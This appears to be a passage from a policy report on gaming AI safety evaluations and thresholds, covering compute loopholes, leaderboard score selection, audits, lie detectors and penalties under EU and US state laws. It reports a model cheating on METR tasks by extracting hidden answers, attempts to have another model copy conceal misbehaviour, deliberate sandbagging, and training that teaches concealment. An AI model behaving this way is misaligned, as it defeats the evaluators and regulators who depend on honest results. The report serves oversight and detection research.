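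*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four ways to make a model more capable with less compute counted toward a threshold. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further, usually on a smaller, specially chosen dataset. Model reuse includes distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of an existing one. Model expansion enlarges a trained model instead of training a bigger one from scratch. A developer can also let the finished model do more computation for each answer.

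| Technique | Training compute it can save | Does the EU threshold count it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | depends on the starting model | probably |
| Model reuse | up to about 90% | unclear if the starting model is below the limit |
| Model expansion | 20 to 76% | not if both models are below the limit |
| More computation per answer | about 99%, for 100 to 1,000 times more computation in use | no |

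Some distilled models match ordinary ones with 60 per cent less training compute. At that rate, a model distilled with 0.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the EU threshold, could be as capable as one trained from scratch with 2 × 10²⁵. The European Commission can still designate such a model on other evidence, but it wouldn't be alerted by the compute count.

The American order didn't say whether fine-tuning counted. A developer could have trained a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and fine-tuned it with another 4 × 10²⁵, staying under the limit at each step while exceeding it in total. Counting all fine-tuning would close this gap, but it would also count the small amounts that developers use to make models better behaved, typically less than 1 per cent of the original training. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest counting fine-tuning only once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original compute.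 They get this figure from a published scaling law in which a model's prediction error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15. The smallest improvement they consider statistically detectable is 2 per cent, which requires

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

times the compute, or about 14.4 per cent more.

Under this rule, a developer could exceed the limit by at most 15 per cent, which would produce a barely detectable gain in general ability. But the rule could miss large gains on particular tasks. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a fine-tuning method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with only 0.1 to 1 per cent of the original compute. Correcting for distillation is also difficult, because the reduction in compute varies so much across their examples. They recommend allowing for a reduction of up to about tenfold, but one of the models they mention took a fiftieth of the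 compute used for the model it learned from.

All four techniques are legal, and developers have good commercial reasons to use them. In the base model, a cheat pays upfront to falsify its result. A developer that distils a model saves money and may also escape regulation, so it can game the threshold without meaning to. Extra computation per answer is an exception, because the developer or its customers pay for it every time they use the model. This is expensive for a mass-market product, but someone with a few dangerous questions could afford it. Pistillo and Villalobos don't accuse any developer of using these techniques to avoid a rule, so this kind of compute gaming remains only a possibility.

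### Tests that find too little

A model's result against a capability threshold depends on what testers manage to get it to do. Testing that fails to draw out what the model can do is called weak elicitation.

Suppose a model succeeds at dangerous tasks in 10 per cent of attempts, and the threshold is success on half the tasks. Testers who allow one attempt per task will report 10 per cent. Testers who allow ten will report about 65 per cent if the attempts are independent, since the chance of failing all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. Both reports are accurate, but only the second triggers extra safeguards. The higher figure is the better guide to danger if a malicious user could try repeatedly and recognise a success.

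A developer that wants a low score can therefore stop working on the test while the score is still comfortably low. An outsider would struggle to distinguish this from a lack of time or skill. This shows only that deliberately weak elicitation is possible, and a developer may test weakly without meaning to mislead anyone.

### Reading and rewriting the threshold

Even a thorough test can leave room for a favourable interpretation. In September 2023, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy required stricter safeguards, grouped into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), if a model reached certain capability thresholds. Anthropic (2026) reports that these thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected.

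Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly, so it can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low, though passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

In this "zone of ambiguity", as Anthropic calls it, a developer can choose the interpretation that suits it. Anthropic chose the cautious one in May 2025, when it activated its ASL-3 safeguards against misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons without being sure they were needed. But it describes the cost of those safeguards as reasonable, and a developer might interpret similar evidence differently if caution meant halting its main business.

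The safeguard requirements were also open to interpretation. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026) writes that people at Anthropic disagreed about whether the ASL-3 security standard required protection against sophisticated employees with authorised access to the model. He considers the stricter version unrealistic in the time available and believes the company probably met the looser one. The company could therefore be in compliance or in breach, depending on what the standard meant. This disagreement about wording doesn't show that anyone misreported the company's security.

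A company that writes its own threshold can change it. Under Anthropic's earlier policy, a model crossed one threshold if it could do the whole job of a remote junior researcher at the company. Anthropic would then have had to explain how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. A model crossed a higher threshold if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) that the new policy replaces both with a single threshold, which a model crosses if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

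Anthropic had already used that measure for its higher threshold, so the change removed the lower one. This makes the policy looser, because a model that could replace a junior researcher no longer triggers the same duty. The redefinition is proven, since Anthropic published it. It was gaming if Anthropic moved the threshold to avoid the duty, but not if it did so because it thought the old one was badly placed.

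### The pressure to find a capability absent

Karnofsky gives an unusually direct account of how a strict threshold can affect the people who judge whether a model has crossed it. He helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and later led the work on the new version of Anthropic's policy.

The earlier policy implied that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. People generally understood the next levels, ASL-4 and ASL-5, to require protecting its models from theft by state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable probability of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the security ready by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the business to a similar degree. Anthropic cites a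 report by the research organisation RAND, which found that the highest of RAND's security levels is "currently not possible".

Finding that a model had crossed the threshold would therefore have severely damaged the company, and Karnofsky thought it would do the public little good. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to declare that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, and he said in a later reply that he meant psychological pressure rather than pressure from executives.

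The base model predicts this pressure. Suppose a developer that wrongly declares a capability absent has a 10 per cent chance of being found out and losing 200 in trust and business. The expected sanction is 20. If the safeguards cost 10, as they might at a level like ASL-3, the developer does better to admit that the model has crossed the threshold. If admitting it means a pause that costs 500, the developer would be better off admitting it only if the penalty were above 5,000. Ambiguous evidence makes the problem worse because outsiders can seldom show that a judgement was wrong, so the chance of detection stays low.

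Karnofsky's account is testimony about incentives and doesn't show that Anthropic falsified a result. He had been pushing for the new policy for about a year, so he had a reason to stress the faults of the old one. But few companies would want to publicise that their staff felt pressure to underrate a danger, which makes his account more credible. Williams and Freund also describe the incentive, but as part of Anthropic's justification for the change, so they don't confirm it independently.

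Karnofsky also gives an example of a threshold that worked. He believes that without something very like the policy, Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help. The work required many teams to cooperate, and a public commitment gave them a common goal. He concludes that such commitments work best when the target is ambitious but achievable, and that an unachievable target distorts both priorities and the assessment of risk.

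### Does removing the consequence remove the commitment?

Anthropic released version 3.0 of the policy on 24 February 2026. It dropped the implied commitment to pause and turned the most demanding safeguards, including protection against theft by states, into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 safeguards. It also promised to publish a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a Risk Report on the dangers of its models and the reasons for going ahead with them.

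Karnofsky expects honest Risk Reports to be easier to write when a finding of high risk doesn't automatically bring severe consequences for the company. He also argues that a pause by one company would mostly help its competitors. The earlier policy already allowed Anthropic to weaken its safeguards if a competitor was moving ahead without equivalent ones.

Several people who replied to Karnofsky's post objected that without the consequence, little of the commitment remained. One agreed that Anthropic now had less reason to pretend its models were safe, but noted that it was also free to release very unsafe ones. This critic expected the pressure to continue because safety would still conflict with commercial success. Another reported hearing from Anthropic employees more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and argued that a company hasn't committed itself to anything if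 it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Karnofsky answered that changing it had taken a long and difficult year, and that he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They would rather a company be open about what it won't do than leave in place a promise it is likely to break, and they had already thought a pause unlikely. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without adopting the extra reporting.

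The critics seem right that Anthropic has dropped its commitment at the higher thresholds, and Karnofsky hardly disputes it. How much this reduces safety depends on whether Anthropic would ever have paused, which nobody can now observe. The benefit of the Risk Reports depends on whether anyone acts on them. In Gujarat, more truthful audits reduced pollution mainly at plants that the regulator was likely to punish, whereas nobody is required to act when a Risk Report identifies a high risk.

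Anthropic could instead have kept the consequence and let outsiders judge whether a model had crossed the threshold. Karnofsky calls external review high-stakes and experimental, and says reviewers without conflicts of interest are hard to find. Version 3.0 requires external review only when a model is extremely capable and Anthropic has significantly redacted the report, although the company is already running trials. Until that requirement applies, Anthropic will largely be judging its own work, as Williams and Freund note.

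### Publishing the best of many scores

A developer can get a higher score by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied this practice in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, using Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare anonymous answers from two AI models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to score and rank the models, and developers care about the ranking because the press and the industry follow it closely.

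The site let developers test unreleased versions privately and choose which scores to make public. Between January and March 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues counted 27 of these private versions from Meta, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. Meta's total was 43 including versions on a separate ranking for models that handle images.

Picking the highest score from several versions of a model overstates performance even if every version is equally good, because each score depends partly on luck. Suppose chance typically moves a score about 10 points up or down (one standard deviation). The higher of two scores will then be about 6 points too high on average, the highest of ten about 15, and the highest of 27 about 20.

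To test the effect, Singh, Nan and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. Part of this larger gap may exist because voters actually preferred one version.

The website's operator, LMArena, disputes the findings. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that the identical models' scores were within the normal margin of error, and that any developer may submit as many private versions as the site has room for. The first point is correct but doesn't answer the objection, because a developer that picks the best of many scores benefits from that margin of error. A single pair of scores can't show how large the benefit usually is, and the paper's simulations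 don't settle this either, since the paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 from 20 in another.

Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the site, and they say their own experience of submitting models prompted the study. LMArena defends private testing as policy, which confirms that it happened. But the researchers couldn't see the scores of other companies' private versions, so how much the testing raised any particular company's score is unknown.

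Developers can also raise a score by training on the site's data. When Singh, Nan and colleagues increased the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on a test built from similar questions rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. The model had become better at answering that kind of question, but it gained little on other tasks.

Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, made a more serious allegation about Llama 4. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. His account deserves weight because he was a senior insider, but he was leaving and openly critical of the company, so it is best treated as a strong allegation. It also concerns commercial benchmarks,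 so it is not evidence that Meta falsified a safety result.

The site has since published stricter rules, in April (Arena, 2026), which require a developer to confirm in writing that the version it tested before release is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, the site removes the model from the ranking until the site can retest it. Swapping models now breaks the rules, but a developer that tests 27 versions and releases the luckiest one can still sign the confirmation truthfully.

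The same method could get an unsafe model past a safety test. Suppose an unsafe model has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. A developer that tests 27 equally unsafe versions, with independent results, has a 75 per cent chance that at least one will pass. Singh, Nan and colleagues recommend publishing every score and limiting how many private versions a developer can test, for instance to three at a time. If a safety test allowed only three attempts in total, the chance would fall to 14 per cent. Their evidence makes this kind of gaming plausible for safety tests, but they didn't study any.

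### When the model games the test

In all these cases, people choose how to test a model or what to report, but a model can also exploit a test by itself. METR (2026) ran into this problem in June when it tried to measure the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the test had more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day. METR says a model is cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, its submission included code designed to reveal the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6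 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up.

The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with those attempts.

| Treatment of attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

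METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Counting the attempts as failures assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the model couldn't have done the tasks honestly. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. But finding a flaw in a test environment is also a skill that could be dangerous elsewhere, so a low figure isn't necessarily the cautious one.

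If a capability threshold had been set at 40 hours, the choice of scoring method would have decided whether the model crossed it. METR instead relied on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other benchmark results that OpenAI shared. It concluded that the model's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of existing models, and that the model did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. That conclusion may well be right, but it depended partly on OpenAI's figures because the independent measurement had failed. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's report before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

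METR observed the model cheating, which proves that it happened but is not evidence that OpenAI told the model to cheat. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's written reasoning, which helps outsiders see what the model is doing. The cheating tended to raise the capability score, whereas a developer trying to stay below a capability threshold would want a lower one.

A model that recognises a test could also hide an ability or behave better than usual. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol was substantially aware of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. OpenAI had also told METR about incidents that included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. These observations make sandbagging a more realistic concern, but they don't show that GPT-5.6 Sol deliberately underperformed.

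METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so open, because this suggested that OpenAI could also catch worse problems. If future models misbehave much less, METR may become more worried, because the models may have learned to avoid detection. In the Volkswagen case, researchers wrongly took the cars' excellent laboratory results as a sign that the emission controls were working.

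### Why a fine on the developer works only indirectly

Becker's rule assumes that whoever decides to cheat also bears the penalty. But an AI model doesn't pay fines, and its behaviour during a test depends largely on how the developer trained it and what instructions it receives. A fine can change that behaviour only by giving the developer a reason to train, instruct or monitor the model differently.

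Fining developers for detected cheating may not produce the intended result. Suppose a model cheats on 40 per cent of tests, monitors catch half of that cheating, and the developer pays a fine of 100 for each case they catch. The developer can pay 12 per test for training that removes most of the cheating, or 5 per test to penalise the model whenever a monitor catches it, which in this example teaches the model to hide its cheating.

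| Developer's choice | Tests with cheating | Tests with cheating that monitors notice | Expected fine | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 40% | 20% | 20 | 20 |
| Training that removes most cheating | 10% | 5% | 5 | 17 |
| Training that teaches concealment | 40% | 4% | 4 | 9 |

The developer saves the most money by training the model to conceal its cheating, and it may do so in good faith. Detected cheating would fall from 20 per cent to 4 or 5 per cent in its records under either kind of training, so it could easily believe that the cheaper kind had worked. METR praises OpenAI for not training its models against their written reasoning, because such training could encourage them to hide their intentions.

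An employer can threaten to dismiss staff who break the law, and they understand the threat before they act, but a developer can't assume that a model will respond in the same way. Fining the developer for every incident would also give it a reason to monitor less. OpenAI found the incidents it shared with METR through extensive monitoring of its own use of the model. Penalties for concealing incidents, or for failing to look for them, would apply to the developer's own decisions.

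## How well can manipulated AI evaluations be detected?

A penalty for manipulating an AI evaluation deters a developer only if auditors can tell manipulated results from genuine ones. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors can do this. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and the research organisation FAR.AI ran a contest between a team that prepared AI models and a team that audited them.

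### An auditing contest

The first team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they deliberately underperformed on some tasks. The other three were honest, though two had odd habits that might make them look suspicious, such as switching languages partway through an answer. Three or four auditors had to identify the sandbaggers. To win, they had to be at least 90 per cent confident that each sandbagger was sandbagging, and at most 50 per cent confident that each honest model was.

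After a practice round with easier models, the main contest used the same five models in two phases. In the first, the auditors could question the models and examine their internal activity. In the second, they could also train the models.

| Round | Working time allowed | Sandbaggers caught | Honest models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, easier models | 40 hours | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| Main contest, no training | 160 hours | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
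| Main contest, training allowed | 80 hours | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |

After the first phase, the auditors were confident that only one of the five models was fit to deploy, but it was a sandbagger. They also judged an honest model 95 per cent likely to be sandbagging. It was a small model padded to look bigger, so they expected better performance than it could give.

Taylor and colleagues think the auditors probably exaggerated their confidence because of the rules for winning. They also warn that ten models and one team of auditors are too few to estimate detection rates.

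The auditors had better evidence than they realised. They had looked for signs of deception using probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The probes gave clearly higher readings for the sandbagger that the auditors wanted to deploy. But the probes also reacted to harmless habits in other models, such as double negatives, and the auditors didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

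### Training a model to show what it can do

In the second phase, the auditors repeatedly trained the suspect model on one correct answer written by a stronger model. One example can't teach a model much chemistry or programming, so if the score jumps, the training probably got the model to use an ability it already had.

This exposed the sandbagger that the auditors had missed, which was underperforming on many tasks. The other sandbagger underperformed only on computer security puzzles, and the auditors ran out of time to train it on those. Training it on other tasks didn't raise its score on the puzzles, so they dropped their earlier, correct suspicion that it was sandbagging. When Taylor and colleagues later trained it on a security puzzle, its score rose by about 35 percentage points.

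Honest models improved too, because they can also fall short of their best, for instance by approaching a task badly. One gained 10 points on science questions and stayed under suspicion, because the contest's rules counted a shortfall of 10 points as sandbagging. At noughts and crosses, most models rose to nearly 100 per cent because the opponent always played the same moves and the example showed a successful game. The size of a gain was also a poor measure of how much a model had hidden. The sandbagger that gained 35 points had been hiding only 13.

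For a capability threshold, the regulator may not need to know why the first score was low. If auditors train every model in this way and use the second score, a developer gains nothing by sandbagging, and nobody has to risk accusing an honest developer. Taylor and colleagues recommend this approach in the short term because they found it easier to remove underperformance than to prove it. However, the approach provides no basis for a fine, so a developer would lose little by trying to sandbag.

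The method also needs correct answers to train on, which may not exist for open-ended research. A model that underperforms to serve its own goals might do well during training and still underperform elsewhere. Taylor and colleagues caution that full performance may have been easier to elicit from the contest's sandbagging models than it would be from real sandbaggers.

### Unlikely answers and detectable lies

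Auditors can also look for patterns of answers that an honest model would be unlikely to give. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, adapt a method that examiners use on people. From the answers of up to 192 models to eight safety tests, they estimated how hard each question is and how sharply it separates models. The chance of a safe answer is

1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*m* − *b*))),

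where *m* is the model's general level on the test, *b* is the question's difficulty and *k* is its sharpness. For example, if *k* is 2, a model at level 1 should pass an easy question (*b* = −1) 98 per cent of the time and a hard one (*b* = 2) 12 per cent of the time. It should fail the easy one and pass the hard one only about once in 500 tries. If a model produces many such results, something has probably changed how it answers.

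Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried this method on models they had instructed to be unusually cautious. They call this behaviour sandbagging, though here it makes a model look safer rather than less capable. They set the method to flag 10 per cent of ordinary models. It then caught 90 to 97 per cent of runs in which a model changed its behaviour on some questions. It caught only 35 per cent of runs in which the model changed its behaviour on all of them, because a model that is cautious throughout looks much like a naturally cautious one.

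Comparing a model with its own earlier results caught 84 per cent of those harder cases. Together, the two checks caught 94 to 97 per cent of cases of each kind. But either check can wrongly flag an honest model, so the combined false-alarm rate may be above 10 per cent, and the comparison only works if the earlier results weren't manipulated. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues didn't test models trained to evade the checks.

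An auditor can also ask a model whether it underperformed and try to judge whether the answer is a lie. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors on 13 models trained to conceal something, such as deliberately poor maths. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so

hit rate − false-alarm rate = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1.

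One detector, an AI model that read the suspect's written reasoning, scored 0.82, a gap of 0.64 between the two rates. The other three, which used a model's internal activity or the probabilities it assigned to its answers, scored between 0.50 (no better than guessing) and 0.65. These three had scored 0.81 to 0.85 when models lied because of an instruction rather than their training.

The detector that read the reasoning had an advantage, because Cooney and colleagues used that same reasoning to check the models' hidden beliefs. They conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. They also corrected a calibration error in an earlier study, which cut that study's hit rate from at least 96 per cent to 73 per cent.

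Detection also depends heavily on how a model was trained to hide something. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave an automated investigator 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country. The investigator could make ten guesses per run, and one of them was right in 35.5 per cent of runs when it could only converse with the model, and in 58 per cent with the best extra tool. That tool helped greatly with models trained by one method and hardly at all with some of the others. Every model had a hidden behaviour, so these figures don't measure how often the investigator would report one in a model that had none.

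### Is the tested model the one in use?

Even an accurate test does not protect people if the developer then deploys a different model. *API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a check on whether an online service sometimes swaps in a cheaper model than the one it advertises. The check measures how surprising each answer would be if it came from the advertised model. An honest provider's settings can also affect this measure, but they tend to raise or lower it for all the answers together, so the check adjusts for any common shift and counts the answers that still stand out.

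The researchers ran the check on 26 honest services, using 200 requests each time, and the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 per cent for any service. When one answer in ten came from a substitute model, the check caught the swap at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In one of the other three, where the substitute was an earlier release of the same model, it never caught the swap. The requests cost less than 16 cents per check, but the auditor needs a full copy of the advertised model, which a developer may refuse to hand over.

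Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' version needs only a record of the tested model's answers. They asked each of 16 services 500 questions and correctly identified 13 of the 14 distinct models behind them. A match shows that the service behaves like the tested model on those questions, but doesn't prove that the two are identical.

### What each level of access can establish

How much an auditor can establish depends on what the company lets it see. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in *Frontier AI Auditing*.

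| Level | Access | What the auditor can conclude | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks of queries to several versions of a model, and some internal documents | Standard tests found no dangerous ability in this system | Abilities that take skill to draw out, and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of partial access to the model's workings, with test logs and staff interviews | The company ran the sampled tests as it described, and the audited model is the deployed one | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud |
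| AAL-3, high | Years of full access to every model, with authority to examine any decision | The company has no major undisclosed training runs | Tampered monitoring equipment, or collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks on hardware and records, with surprise inspections | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it is trying to cheat | Entirely new ways of cheating |

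Checking that the tested model is the deployed one therefore starts at AAL-2. An AAL-1 auditor relies largely on what the company tells it, so a developer intent on deceiving it is unlikely to be caught. The training method from the contest also needs more than AAL-1 access, because an auditor who can only send queries can't retrain the model.

Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be feasible by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in early and late 2027 if investment began soon, but were very unsure. They roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. Some of the co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including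 METR and Apollo Research, and might benefit from more demand for audits. Brundage and colleagues nonetheless openly acknowledge that current audits can rule out little.

### Checking again after release

Developers keep changing their systems, so an audit's conclusions can go out of date within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues want conclusions to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. They also want automatic monitoring, and fresh reviews after a major release or a serious incident.

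Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulate repeated audits of this kind. A firm reports a figure every six months for six years, and an auditor checks some of the 12 reports. When it checks one, it sees the true figure and flags the report if the difference is more than

1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*),

where *r* is the reported figure, expressed as a share, and *n* is the number of cases behind it. At a reported 50 per cent, this margin is 3.1 percentage points with 1,000 cases and 9.8 with 100.

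When a firm overstated its figure by 5 points and had 1,000 cases, the auditor caught it at the first audit under every policy tested. With 100 cases, the same overstatement fell within the margin, and the auditor never caught it under any of the three fixed schedules. Requiring at least 500 cases solved this, but would also flag an honest firm with few cases to report.

Secrecy mattered as much as sample size. An auditor that chose four reports at random and kept the choice secret caught the firm in all 30 runs, usually within the first few reports. No policy caught the firm when it knew which reports the auditor would check.

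More audits also mean more false alarms. Honest reports failed about 5 per cent of single audits because of sampling error, but over four audits 16.5 to 19.5 per cent of honest firms failed at least once. Widening the margin to allow for the number of audits reduced that share to 6.5 per cent or less. But detecting a firm whose overstatement varied then took 4.2 reporting periods on average, up from 2.7.

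These rates depend on an auditor that always learns the true figure, which no auditor of AI systems can do. Burnat and Davidson chose the size of the misreports themselves and did not fit the simulation to real firms. The simulation also leaves out money, so it can't show whether a firm would choose to cheat.

Incident reports provide evidence from actual use, as road tests did for Volkswagen. If criminals use a model for something its developer said it could not do, its low test score was wrong. But this evidence arrives after the harm, and it may not show whether the developer hid the ability or just tested badly. A rare and very dangerous ability might also cause no incidents for years.

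### What employees know

An employee may know things that no outside test can show, such as whether a manager deliberately left out a bad result. In Brundage and colleagues' framework, AAL-2 auditors interview staff in several departments to compare written policy with practice. At AAL-4, whistleblowers can earn bounties for revealing theft or unaccounted-for computing power. A regulator could offer similar bounties for evidence of falsified tests.

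Suppose each person who knows about a falsification has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it, whatever the others do. If five people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10 per cent. If 20 know, it is 33 per cent. If audits alone catch 15 per cent of such cases, the 20 potential whistleblowers raise the total to about 43 per cent.

Colleagues influence one another, so the true chance that someone reports manipulation may be much lower. Volkswagen's emissions-cheating software ran for years even though the company's engineers had written it. Bounties and legal protection could make each person more likely to report, but they might also attract false accusations. A regulator should therefore pay a bounty only when other evidence confirms a report.

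Whistleblowing works best against falsification that involves many people or leaves records. A small team that stops testing early may never discuss why, and if a model underperforms without being told to, employees may not know.

### From laboratory rates to deterrence

The earlier compliance condition shows what these detection rates could achieve. With the settings used there (audits of half the firms, a fine of 100 and a falsification cost of 2), honesty pays if it costs no more than

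2 + 50 × (hit rate − false-alarm rate).

| Method and type of manipulation | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Highest compliance cost at which honesty pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer patterns, behaviour changed on some questions | 0.90 | 0.10 | 42 |
| Answer patterns, behaviour changed on all questions | 0.35 | 0.10 | 14.5 |
| Lie detector that reads reasoning | gap of 0.64 | | 34 |
| Best of the other lie detectors | gap of 0.30 | | 17 |
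| Sandbagging contest, no training | 0.50 | 1.00 | none |
| Sandbagging contest, training allowed | 0.50 | 0.67 | none |

The first two rows describe the same method. A developer that knew the method's weakness would change the model's behaviour on every question, so the second row shows how well the method alone would deter cheating. In the contest, the auditors flagged honest models more often than sandbagging ones. Fines based on their verdicts would have made cheating the better choice even if honesty itself cost nothing, although the two contest rows are based on only five models.

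Detectors will probably catch a smaller share of cheats in real use than in the laboratory, because most of the cheats in these studies did not adapt to the detector. Detectors may also raise false alarms more often, since real honest models will have oddities that researchers didn't think to include. The *API-TAIL* false-alarm figure is the closest to a real-world rate because it comes from services in use, but the researchers assembled the study's dishonest cases themselves.

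The detection probability also depends on steps before and after the test, such as getting access and imposing a fine. Suppose auditors get the access they need in half of their audits, and a quarter of their findings lead to a fine. In the first row, a cheating developer's chance of paying the fine falls from 45 per cent to under 6 per cent. Fewer honest developers pay wrongful fines too, but the highest compliance cost at which honesty is more profitable than cheating still drops from 42 to 7.

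Nobody can calculate the real-world detection rate from detected cases alone, because that also requires knowing how many cases went undetected. The re-checks in Gujarat gave an estimate of that number, and an AI regulator could get a similar estimate by secretly including models with known hidden abilities among those it sends to auditors.

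## Would present AI rules deter manipulation?

The fine for misreporting a safety result can range from nothing to 3 per cent of a developer's worldwide revenue, depending on which rule the developer breaks.

The largest fine is set by *Article 101* of the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission fine the maker of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can impose the fine for breaking the Act's rules, for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, and for refusing it access to documents or to the model itself. Negligent breaches are covered as well as intentional ones.

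California, New York and Illinois have passed very similar laws. California's Senate Bill 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), came first. New York followed with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and Illinois with the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed in July 2026. All three cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and count fine-tuning towards that total, which closes a gap in the revoked federal order.

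Most duties fall on "large frontier developers", which build frontier models and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that includes the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must also report serious incidents and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

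| Law | Who checks | Maximum fine for a false or missing safety report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | The Commission, which can demand documents and evaluate the model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | The Office of Emergency Services receives reports, and the Attorney General sues | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | An office in the Department of Financial Services receives reports, and the Attorney General sues | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
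| Illinois SB 315 | As in New York but with the state's emergency agency, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The White House accord that leading AI companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary, so it adds no fine to this list.

All four fines are graded and capped. The state fines rise with the severity of the violation, and the Commission has to consider how grave the breach was and how long it lasted. But a graded fine works like a lump sum once it reaches its cap, and any serious falsification would probably justify the full $1 million. A company could then pay the same fine for hiding a very dangerous capability as for hiding a slightly excessive one. The European cap rises with the company's size, not the size of the shortfall.

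New York and Illinois also charge large developers $1,000 a day for false information in a disclosure statement they must file. The penalty has no stated cap, but it comes to only $365,000 a year. It also has little to do with safety results, because the statement mainly identifies the company's owners, offices and contacts.

California cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, New York cut its maximums from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, closer to California's.

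### What counts as a false report?

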